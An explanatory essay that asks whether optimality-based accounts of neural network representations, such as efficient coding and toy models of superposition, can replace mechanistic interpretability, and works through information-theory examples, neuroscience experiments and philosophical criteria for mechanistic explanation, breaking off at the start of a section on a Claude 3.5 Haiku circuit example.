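# Can optimality-based explanations of neural network representations replace mechanistic interpretability?

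## What it means to explain a network's representations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations, each of which produces a pattern of numbers called activations. The pattern that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. Engineers choose an architecture, training data, an objective and a rule for adjusting the network's weights, and the representations form during training without anyone designing them. Researchers can record every activation in a running network, but the numbers are unlabeled, and working out what they stand for has become a research field.

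Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal interactions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) add a practical test: knowledge of the mechanisms should help people predict what the network will do or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. An optimality explanation derives the best representation for a given objective, data distribution and set of constraints, then compares it with the representation found in the network. A match raises the question of whether researchers still need to study the network's mechanisms. That study is slow, and Sharkey and colleagues note that it has historically taken considerable manual effort, mostly on models smaller than the leading ones.

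### How a transformer turns text into predictions

Current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words). A table called the embedding assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every layer reads from the stream and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

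Each layer makes two additions to the stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives them in a form close to this:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention moves information from one token position to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each drawing on earlier positions in its own pattern. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the vector at a single position. Both steps add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and all of these outputs. The unembedding matrix converts that sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

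Training minimises the next-token loss, the average over a large body of text of

−log₂ q(next token | preceding tokens),

where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. With a logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/8 costs three. The training procedure changes the weights, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the average. In this plain form the loss contains the output probabilities and no term for the activations, so training shapes a representation only through its effect on the predictions. An optimality explanation of a representation therefore has to bring in something more, such as a limit on the number of dimensions, before it can favour one pattern of activations over another.

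A network's optimal predictions do not necessarily determine its representations, as a transformer with no layers shows. Elhage and colleagues consider a model that embeds a token with a matrix W_E and immediately unembeds it with a matrix W_U. The model has access only to the current token, so it predicts best when the product W_U W_E approximates the log-likelihood of each token following each other token. Anyone with a table of token-pair counts can work out those target scores without inspecting the model. But the optimum constrains only the product, not the individual matrices. If we rotate every embedding vector and rotate the unembedding to match, the predictions stay the same while the numbers in the representation change. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream of a full transformer can be rotated in the same way, so no single entry of the vector has a privileged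 meaning.

### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that an activation vector h is roughly a weighted sum,

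h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where each d is the direction of a feature and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. When there are more features than dimensions the directions have to overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. None of this is settled. Sharkey and colleagues report that satisfying formal definitions of a feature remain elusive, and that later work has refuted the early assumption that features are one-dimensional. A feature can also be a curve that runs through several dimensions.

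A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. Many transformers use two attention heads in different layers to predict that "Sally" comes next. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before. At the second "Aunt", the head in the later layer finds the position with the matching record and copies "Sally" as its prediction. Elhage and colleagues named this later kind of head an induction head and found it only in models with at least two attention layers, which is expected if the second step depends on the first.

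To find out whether a representation contains a particular variable, researchers often train a linear probe. They collect activations h, label each with the value of the variable, and fit the weights w and b so that w·h + b predicts the labels, leaving the network unchanged. Sawant and Krejčí compare probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. The comparison also fits the limits of probes, which show that information is present at a layer but not what the network does with it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed even on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

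Researchers can address that gap with an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal activation that tests whether the output changes as predicted. The most common kind, activation patching, takes three runs of the model, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). In the "Aunt Sally" case, a researcher could run the original text, run a copy in which "Mary" replaces "Sally", and then run the original again with one activation replaced by its value from the "Mary" run. If the prediction moves from "Sally" towards "Mary", that activation carries the name to the output. If the prediction doesn't change, the activation may still correlate perfectly with the name. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes how Wang and colleagues used patching to identify a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, that picks out the indirect object of a sentence.

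### A code that one can predict without opening the encoder

Information theory offers a much simpler case of explanation by optimality, small enough to work through completely. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Claude Shannon introduced entropy into the study of communication in 1948. *The Mathematics of Communication*, a Stony Brook University mathematics page, describes it as the average number of bits per symbol in an ideal code, where a symbol of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The next-token loss is the same kind of code length, calculated with the model's probabilities inside the logarithm.

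Suppose a source emits four symbols, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each independently of the last. Its entropy is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

An encoder in a sealed box turns each symbol into a string of 0s and 1s. No string forms the beginning of another, so a receiver can cut up the stream without separators. No code of this kind can average fewer than 1.75 digits per symbol. Giving every symbol two digits would average 2. Two codes that reach the minimum are these:

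| Symbol | Probability | Ideal length in bits | One best code | Another best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 | 01 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 | 001 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 | 000 |

Only the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 reach 1.75. So a person who knows the probabilities, and has reason to believe that the encoder is the best possible, can predict the lengths without inspecting the encoder. Measurement could refute this prediction. If the code for C had two digits, either the encoder would fall short of the optimum or its designer would have aimed at something other than brevity.

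The example is unusual because a code can attain its minimum exactly, which is possible only when every probability is a power of 1/2, as *The Mathematics of Communication* notes. For English letters plus the space, the page gives an optimum of 4.13 bits per character, which a letter-by-letter code can only come close to. A fixed-length code for the 27 characters would need 5 bits per character.

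Knowing the optimal code lengths does not determine which code the box uses or how it works. Eight codes have the right lengths, since one can swap 0 and 1 at each of the three points where the strings branch, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer any of them. The box might contain a lookup table with four entries, or it might run a chain of tests: if the symbol is A, output 0 and stop; otherwise output 1 and test for B, and so on. The two designs produce identical strings from identical inputs, so only an intervention can distinguish them. Changing one entry in the lookup table changes the output for one symbol, whereas jamming the test for B so that it always succeeds makes both C and D come out as 10.

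What the receiver does with the code is a further matter, and mutual information helps to make it precise. The mutual information between X and Z is the number of bits that knowing one tells you about the other:

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x,z) log₂ [p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z))] = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where H(X|Z) is the average entropy of X that remains for someone who knows Z. A complete codeword leaves no doubt about its symbol, so the mutual information between symbol and codeword is the full 1.75 bits. Now let the receiver be an alarm that checks only the first digit and rings for anything other than A. Half the time that digit settles the symbol. The other half it leaves B, C and D in play with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, an entropy of 1.5 bits. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.75 bits, and the first digit therefore carries exactly 1 bit about the symbol. The other 0.75 bits are in the code and have no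 effect on the alarm. A sufficiently flexible probe on the codewords would nevertheless recover all four symbols. Sharkey and colleagues put the point generally: an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between a representation and a concept, and that quantity is silent about use.

### Three questions and two claims

There are at least three things to explain about the sealed box: why the encoder has this code and not a longer one, what each string in the code is, and how the box computes the strings and the receiver uses them. Optimality explains the first well. It determines the lengths of the strings but not the strings themselves, and it doesn't explain how they are computed or used.

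*On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction between descriptive, mechanistic and normative explanations, which answer "what", "how" and "why" questions. Its example is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus whose activity depends on where the animal is. A descriptive model states the relation between position and firing, a mechanistic model derives the firing from the cell's inputs and connections, and a normative model explains it by the animal's need to encode its location. A normative explanation requires a stated goal, a set of constraints and the assumption that some process, usually evolution, has optimised the system. Levenstein and colleagues concede that evolution does not guarantee an optimum.

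The first two requirements are easier to meet for a language model. Engineers wrote its training objective as a formula, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the architecture, data, task and learning rule are all explicit and measurable. The third requirement remains an assumption, because training, like evolution, can stop short of the best solution.

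Two claims about optimality explanations are easy to confuse. The modest claim is that they can show why a network has a certain kind of representation, while other methods answer the what- and how-questions. The replacement claim is that a good enough account of the optimum makes separate answers to those questions unnecessary, so researchers don't need to trace circuits.

Hardly anyone asserts outright that optimality-based explanations can replace mechanistic interpretability. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory that derives a network's hidden representations and final weights from first principles, though they are more interested in the dynamics of training than in its ideal end point. They expect their theory to have a "symbiotic and mutually supportive relationship" with mechanistic interpretability, comparing their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.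 Levenstein and colleagues likewise hold that a theoretical account of any neural phenomenon needs all three kinds of explanation. Sharkey and colleagues, writing from the mechanistic side, hope that researchers can use theories of why networks generalise to divide a network into the right parts.

The replacement claim is still worth testing because it is easier to assume than to defend. A researcher who has matched a representation to a predicted optimum may well consider the representation fully explained. For that to be justified, the network would have to reach the optimum, or come close enough for the researcher's purpose. The optimum would also have to determine the representation in as much detail as that purpose requires. In the four-symbol code, it doesn't determine the codewords, so it is not enough for someone who wants to know them. Finally, the rest of the network would have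 to use the representation as the explanation supposes.

How much detail an explanation needs depends on what it is used for. Someone buying storage for the four-symbol messages needs to know nothing about the box except the figure of 1.75 bits. Someone reading one of the messages needs the codewords, and someone predicting what a damaged encoder will output needs to know the wiring.

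## The case for explaining representations by what is optimal

The idea that one can predict a code from what it has to convey entered neuroscience through vision research. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons represent natural scenes and sounds with as few spikes (the brief electrical pulses neurons use to communicate) as possible. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to be about equally bright, so if each neuron encoded the brightness of one point, neurons for neighbouring points would carry mostly the same information. Barlow's principle, now called efficient coding, predicts that early vision removes this redundancy.

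Thirty-five years later Dan, Atick and Reid tested this by showing films of natural scenes to cats while recording from the relay station between the eye and the cortex. The films were full of correlations, most of which were missing from the neural signals. The approach is appealing because measuring the statistics of natural scenes takes only a camera, whereas tracing the wiring behind a neuron's response can take years.

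### Deriving a code from frequencies

The central result of efficient coding can be derived in a few lines of calculus. Suppose that a system represents a quantity n, such as a brightness or a number, by a single coordinate φ(n), which might be a neuron's voltage or a position along a line in activation space. The coordinate increases with n over a range from 0 to 1, and any readout of it has a small random error whose typical size is the same everywhere. The slope φ′(n) then measures how well the system can tell apart values close to n. Doubling the slope there doubles the distance between the coordinates of neighbouring values, but leaves less of the range for other values.

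With small errors, the mutual information between n and the coordinate as read is a constant plus the average of log₂ φ′(n). The most informative code therefore maximises

∫ p(n) log φ′(n) dn, subject to ∫ φ′(n) dn = 1,

where p(n) is the probability of n. To solve this, we subtract λ∫φ′(n)dn, with λ a Lagrange multiplier that enforces the constraint, and set the derivative with respect to φ′(n) to zero at every n:

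p(n)/φ′(n) − λ = 0, so φ′(n) = p(n)/λ.

The ratio p/φ′ measures how much a little extra range at n would improve the code. If the ratio were larger at one value than at another, moving some range from the second to the first would help, so at the optimum it is the same everywhere. Both p and φ′ integrate to 1, so λ = 1 and the slope at each value equals the probability of that value. The coordinate φ(n) is therefore the fraction of occurrences at or below n. With a range of a different size, the slope would be proportional to the probability.

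Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, apply this derivation to numbers in text, whose frequency falls roughly as 1/n. On the range from 1 to 1000 the probabilities must integrate to 1, so p(n) = 1/(n ln 1000), and adding them up from 1 gives

φ(n) = ln n / ln 1000 = (log₁₀ n)/3.

The best code is logarithmic. For numbers from 1 to 1000, it places 10 a third of the way along the range and 100 two thirds, and every doubling takes up a tenth of the range. A reader that can separate positions 1/300 of the range apart can distinguish numbers that differ by about 2.3 per cent, however large they are. Spacing the numbers evenly would lose about 2.2 bits per number.

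Wu and colleagues offer this as a standard for an idealised coordinate, and the language models they tested only partly meet it. It is still attractive as an explanation because an entire curve follows from one fact about the data and one about the system's limits, with nothing to adjust afterwards.

### Flies, edges and the choice of objective

In 1981, Simon Laughlin tested the same mathematics on the fly's eye, in an experiment that Bialek (2002) describes in *Thinking about the brain*. Laughlin built an electronic light detector with the same field of view and colour sensitivity as the fly's retina, and scanned natural scenes with it to find how often each light intensity occurs. He also measured how strongly the fly's large monopolar cells, which receive their input directly from the photoreceptors, respond to flashes of different intensities. According to the theory, the response curve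 should be the cumulative distribution of intensities, scaled to the cell's voltage range. The two curves agreed closely, and Laughlin had no free parameters to adjust to make them fit, because he had measured the intensities and the responses independently.

This is close to the best evidence there is for an optimality explanation, although the signal has only one dimension. The analysis ignores time, as Bialek notes, and does not address how the cell's membrane and synapses produce the curve. Neurons also do not always reach the optimum. In 2012 Doi and colleagues compared retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, with an ideal model subject to similar limits, and estimated that the cells were about 80 per cent efficient.

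Bruno Olshausen and David Field extended the approach in 1996 from a single quantity to whole images. Their model describes a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns learned from natural images. The objective is to reproduce the patch accurately while keeping most of the weights at or near zero, which makes the code sparse. The learned patterns were small, oriented and edge-like, much like the stimuli that best excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex, even though Olshausen and Field had not built edges into the objective. Four years later Vinje and Gallant recorded from the primary visual cortex of awake macaques and found that the activity became sparser as natural images filled more of the visual field.

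Both results concern early vision. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) tested how far up the visual hierarchy the principle applies. They built an 11-layer network, trained without labels or a task, in which each layer compresses its input onto the directions of greatest variation in natural images. Early layers came to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to textures, shapes and objects. They then showed people a group of images that activated one channel of the last layer either strongly or weakly, and asked which of two other groups it matched. People chose correctly 87 per cent of the time when the network had learned from 10,000 images, compared with 68 per cent for an untrained copy and 96 per cent for a conventional network trained with labels on the full ImageNet.

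Passi and colleagues' network, however, doesn't use Olshausen and Field's objective. It follows a proposal that the higher stages of vision should devote most resources to the most variable features, whereas early stages should even out the variation. Both objectives count as efficient coding, so anyone who calls a code optimal must state the conditions. *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2018) lists four: the set of possible codes, the signals and their frequencies, the noise, and the resources needed to run the system.

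The objective itself can change the answer considerably. Ganguli and Simoncelli consider a population of cells that each respond best to one value. To convey the most information, the density of cells should be proportional to p. To make the average squared discrimination error as small as possible, it should be proportional to the square root of p. Applied to numbers with frequency 1/n, the two rules give very different populations:

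| Number | Share of cells at or below it, most information | Share of cells at or below it, least discrimination error | Share with even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher could choose an objective that makes the population optimal whether 7 or 33 per cent of the cells are below 10. The explanation is therefore convincing only if the researcher chooses the objective before seeing the data or has independent grounds for it.

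### Superposition as an optimality account

Mechanistic interpretability already relies on an optimality-based explanation. Researchers often find that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explained this by studying how a network can best store many features in few dimensions.

Their toy network receives a list x of n feature values, compresses it to a shorter list h = Wx with m entries, and tries to recover the original:

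x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction that stands for feature i, and the entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between directions. Training minimises

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x_i′)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

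Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i·W_j)².

The first term falls as the network represents more features, a gain that Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit. The second is interference, which rises when feature directions overlap. In this linear case, the network never does better by storing more features than it has dimensions. Adding a ReLU changes this by reducing interference. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the error from any negative overlap with the others, and a negative offset can remove small positive overlaps as well. Most of the remaining error arises when several features are active together, which sparsity makes rare.

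Five features in a plane show the effect. When all features were always active, the trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, while the other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by about −0.81. Suppose that the first feature alone is active, with value 1. Taking the directions to have length 1 and leaving out the offset, the five outputs before the ReLU are

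1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

The ReLU removes the negative values and a small negative offset reduces the two errors of 0.31. If the first and third features are active together, the outputs are

0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5,

and the network reports most strongly the second feature, which is absent. At 90 per cent sparsity two or more of the five features are active in only 8 per cent of inputs. At 50 per cent it would happen in 81 per cent, and the pentagon would be a poor choice.

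Elhage and colleagues also calculated the loss for three ways to represent two features in one dimension: keep only the first, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions. The arrangement with the lowest loss depends on the features' sparsity and importance, and it changes abruptly at certain values. The arrangements that trained networks learned closely matched these predictions. When networks had 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how charges that repel one another spread out on a sphere.

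The networks matched the optimum partly because of selection, though. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, had trouble moving from one shape to another and often stopped at an inferior one, so to get clean results in the plane, Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Developers don't train a large language model many times to pick the best geometry. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much of the toy model would carry over to real networks.

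### What later work changed

Some of the later work put the toy model on firmer ground. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, study features that are either on or off and ask when the network can recover exactly which ones are on. They start from a known limit on how far apart directions can be. If n directions share d dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

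√[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))].

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions this comes to about 0.03, so interference between any two features can be small even when there are ten times as many features as dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that with suitable directions the network can recover every combination of up to on the order of √d active features. If it only has to succeed with high probability on random combinations, the number can rise to the order of d/log n. The theorems don't show whether training finds such a code.

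The shapes themselves have matched less well outside the toy setting. Researchers have found related features clustered together in language models, and the months of the year arranged in a circle, whereas the toy model would suggest directions that are spread apart. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, attribute the difference to the assumption that features occur independently. They trained the same kind of network on real text, with each input recording which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so an overlap between their directions helps the network reconstruct both. The months formed a circle because their co-occurrence in the text is cyclical.

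Clusters of related words were clearest with a tight bottleneck of 200 dimensions and weaker with 800. They returned at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors such clusters at the optimum because storing each of n features separately and filtering out the interference requires a sum of squared weights close to n, while a code that exploits correlations among the features needs only about m, the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had already seen correlated features lie side by side or merge when the model had too few dimensions, so the newer work mostly extends their account.

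This episode supports the optimality view in one respect, because correcting the assumptions about the data corrected the prediction. But researchers had seen the clusters and the circle inside language models before Prieto and colleagues derived them. Someone who relied only on the 2022 calculation would have expected the wrong geometry.

According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), work on superposition also led to an interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder, which is a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, connect this method to Olshausen and Field's sparse coding and argue that the mathematics of sparse signals justifies it. They cite a 2015 study in which people picked the odd word out of groups drawn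 from a model's word vectors. Accuracy rose from 57 per cent with the original vectors to 71 per cent with sparse versions. Part of Klindt and colleagues' theory assumes that the trained network has reached the global optimum of its objective. In that sense, mechanistic researchers who look for sparse features already rely on an optimality argument when they decide what to look for.

### A short recipe and millions of weights

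Another argument for this style of explanation does not depend on any particular representation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. Students can learn what the code does, but Lillicrap and Kording wrote that no one could say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, even with every weight available for inspection.

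Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding requires a compact description, and that some skills may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Go has more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸ possible games, and centuries of instructional books have not reduced expert play to a list of rules. Any short list leaves out much that would improve a player's game. Whether a short list is enough depends on how much worse one plays without the omitted rules, and not on the number of games alone, since a large game could have a simple winning strategy.

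Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to resemble networks that play Go. Much of what people know consists of separate facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children or clowns often hold them. No principle generates such facts, so a working model has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should study objectives, architectures and learning rules, and that neuroscientists should study how the brain "learns to work". Knowing the objective, architecture and learning rule also has practical value, since someone can change them to build a different network, while a set of finished weights is of little use beyond its original task.

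The argument establishes that the recipe is easier to understand than the weights, but not that the weights have no intelligible structure. Researchers have since found compact descriptions of some parts of language models, such as induction heads, and Lillicrap and Kording left room for that possibility. Their recipe also differs from an optimality explanation. It includes the learning rule, which an optimality explanation can omit, and it only refers to the data, whereas an optimality explanation has to use the data's statistics.

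A related argument is that studying the parts of a large system is seldom the best way to understand it. Bialek considers the possibility that perception can be explained only by an exhaustive study of all the molecules and cells involved, and dismisses it as "too horrible to discuss". His best evidence is a case in which studying the whole system correctly predicted a property of its parts. In the 1940s, Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne measured the faintest flash a person can see. The number of photons in a dim flash varies at random, so they could infer how many photons a person needs from how the chance of seeing the flash grows with its brightness. Their estimate was five to seven. Those photons land on so broad an area of the retina that two almost never strike the same cell, so single cells must respond to single photons. Experimenters first recorded such responses directly decades later,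 by drawing individual cells into a pipette.

The usual analogy is with a gas, which temperature and pressure describe well even though nobody can list the positions of its molecules. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the analogy applies to brains. Gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, but each neuron may be unique, with a history that goes back to the animal's birth. The same holds for a trained network's weights, and swapping two of them can change what the network does. So the analogy supports summary descriptions of properties that don't depend on individual weights, such as how much information a layer can carry.

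### Reading a network's code from its spectrum

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, pursue properties of that sort in what they call a top-down approach. They begin with the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. If a feature is zero with probability S and takes H bits to specify otherwise, an ideal code needs (1 − S)H bits for its value and a further h(S) bits to record whether it is active, where h(S) is the entropy of that yes-or-no choice. Dividing by H gives the fraction of a dimension that each feature needs, if one dimension holds H bits:

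R = 1 − S + h(S)/H.

At 90 per cent sparsity and 16 bits, R is about 0.13, or nearly eight features per dimension. Marshall and Kirchner report a good fit to the toy networks over a range of sparsities, except where the networks stayed in a more robust but less efficient arrangement, such as opposite pairs. Whether large language models come near such a limit has to be measured.

A maximally dense code would be fragile because it has no redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner consider dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction of neurons in each layer. If each of ten layers loses 20 per cent of its neurons, such a code keeps only about 11 per cent of its information, whereas an error-correcting code can in principle carry 80 per cent of the original capacity through all ten. The best code under noise therefore includes redundancy, and researchers can look for that redundancy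 without interpreting any neurons.

They do this with the eigenspectrum of a layer's activations, which lists how much the activations vary along each principal direction, from largest to smallest. When the spectrum falls steeply, a few directions carry most of the variation, which is a sign of redundancy. The layer uses more of its available space when the spectrum falls slowly. In image networks, more dropout generally produced steeper spectra, as the theory predicts. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI language model, the spectrum fell slowly at every depth.

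Marshall and Kirchner then had GPT-4 explain what activates single neurons in GPT-2 XL and what activates random combinations of all the neurons in a layer. They scored each explanation by how well another model could use it to predict the activations. The random combinations did better in the layers where single neurons did worse, and Marshall and Kirchner recommend using both. They also suggest that a nearly optimal code may be very hard to decode, which would be a problem for anyone who hopes to read a network part by part. For some tasks, they show that any efficient procedure will fail to decode such a code in almost every case.

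If that is right for language models, an optimality-based explanation might be the only kind available for parts of them, though it would be limited. A spectrum can show how much redundancy a layer has but not what the layer represents, because it stays the same under any rotation of the activations, and two layers that store entirely different facts can have identical spectra.

### Does the recipe say what the network learned?

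The obvious objection to all of these arguments is that we can't tell what a network learned from a short training recipe. The same code trained on cookbooks and on court judgments will produce different networks. Lillicrap and Kording concede this, since they hold that most of the information in a working model comes from its data.

Defenders of optimality can reply that their explanations have always used data as well as the recipe. Laughlin derived the response curve of a particular cell from a general principle and a measured distribution of light. The frequencies of numbers yield a particular scale, and word co-occurrences yield a circle of months in a particular order. A small summary of the data was enough in each case because the property being explained depends on the data only through that summary. The toy model even predicts which features a network will leave out, if given a list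 of the features with their importance and sparsity.

The reply fails where no small summary of the data exists. For example, deriving from the data that a network knows clowns hold balloons would require statistics detailed enough to already contain that fact. Even then, the optimum would show only that a good predictor of the text should use the fact, not whether this network learned it or where it stores it.

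The difficulty is sharper in Go, where the training data need not come from outside. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) presented in 2017, learned from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules, the code and the random numbers used in training determine every weight, so a complete description of how the network arose can be quite short. Someone with that description would still have to run the network or look inside it to learn why it prefers one move to another.

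## The case for explaining representations by their mechanisms

Language models raise the same difficulty as AlphaGo Zero. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that studying a model's learning objective and architecture does not show how it performs a task or what capacities it has. Inspecting its weights does not show this either, even though they determine every output. To explain why the model got one question right and another wrong, they think we need to know which parts matter for the behaviour, what each part does and how they interact.

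Proponents of mechanistic explanations worry mainly that very different processes can produce the same good performance. In 2023, Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard stories about characters with false beliefs. Ullman then changed small details of the stories, keeping the false beliefs, and the models did much worse. Either a model that works out what each character knows or one that had memorised patterns from similar stories could have got the original score. Both would predict equally well on the original stories, so the quality of their predictions would not distinguish them.

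### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Philosophers of neuroscience have made this idea a general requirement. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if the model maps onto the mechanism that produces it. As Ross (2015) sets out in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, this means that the model's variables must correspond to the system's parts, or to their activities, properties or organisation, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the parts. Kaplan accepts a partial mapping, but thinks an explanation improves as it includes more of the relevant detail.

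Laughlin's work on the fly's eye shows what the requirement rules out. The theory meets the first half of the requirement, because the curve φ in the derivation corresponds to the cell's voltage response. But the equation φ′(n) = p(n)/λ relates that response to how common each light intensity is in natural scenes. When a flash reaches the eye, photoreceptors and synapses produce the voltage. The frequency of similar flashes presumably shaped the cell during evolution, but it plays no part in producing the response to this one. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, the derivation would predict the response without explaining it.

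That seems too strict, because the derivation does show why the cell has this curve and not another. Ross also rejects the view that only mechanisms explain, arguing that neurons with different ion channels can behave alike for reasons that have little to do with the channels. But mechanists can resist the replacement claim without winning that argument. They only have to show that an optimality explanation leaves out something people need to know.

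Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt the philosophical ideas to neural networks. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable:

- A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself and not the product built around it, which may add tools, a prompt or a rule for choosing among likely tokens.
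- An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't count a 2023 account by Varma and colleagues as ontic, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of how efficient a circuit is.
- A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from input to output without gaps. Explaining the heart by its purpose of pumping blood doesn't qualify, and neither does citing a correlation or a general law.
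- A falsifiable explanation makes claims that evidence could show to be wrong.

An optimality explanation of a network can be model-level and falsifiable, since Laughlin's measured curve might not have matched the predicted one. Whether it is ontic depends on whether the limits in the derivation are the network's real limits or convenient assumptions. It is not causal-mechanistic, because it explains what a code is good for but not the steps that compute it.

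Those steps matter for what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network, and an explanatorily faithful one also matches the network's intermediate stages. Describing the sealed box that encodes four symbols as a lookup table would be behaviourally faithful even if the box really ran a chain of tests.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define representation partly in causal terms. Following the philosopher Harding, they say that activations represent a property only if they meet three conditions. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network perform worse. Third, inserting activations from another input must be able to make the network get the property wrong. Millière and Buckner give an example that meets only the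 first condition. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, a good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

A researcher who derives the optimal code and finds it with a linear probe has shown that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. This is probably the mechanists' best argument against the replacement claim, because it applies even when the predicted code matches the measured one perfectly. Many researchers use "representation" to mean any pattern of activations, but they would still have to show separately that the network uses the pattern.

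### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known example of a mechanistic explanation in a commercial model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, continued the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Both methods give the right answer, so we can't tell which one the model used just by knowing the best prediction.

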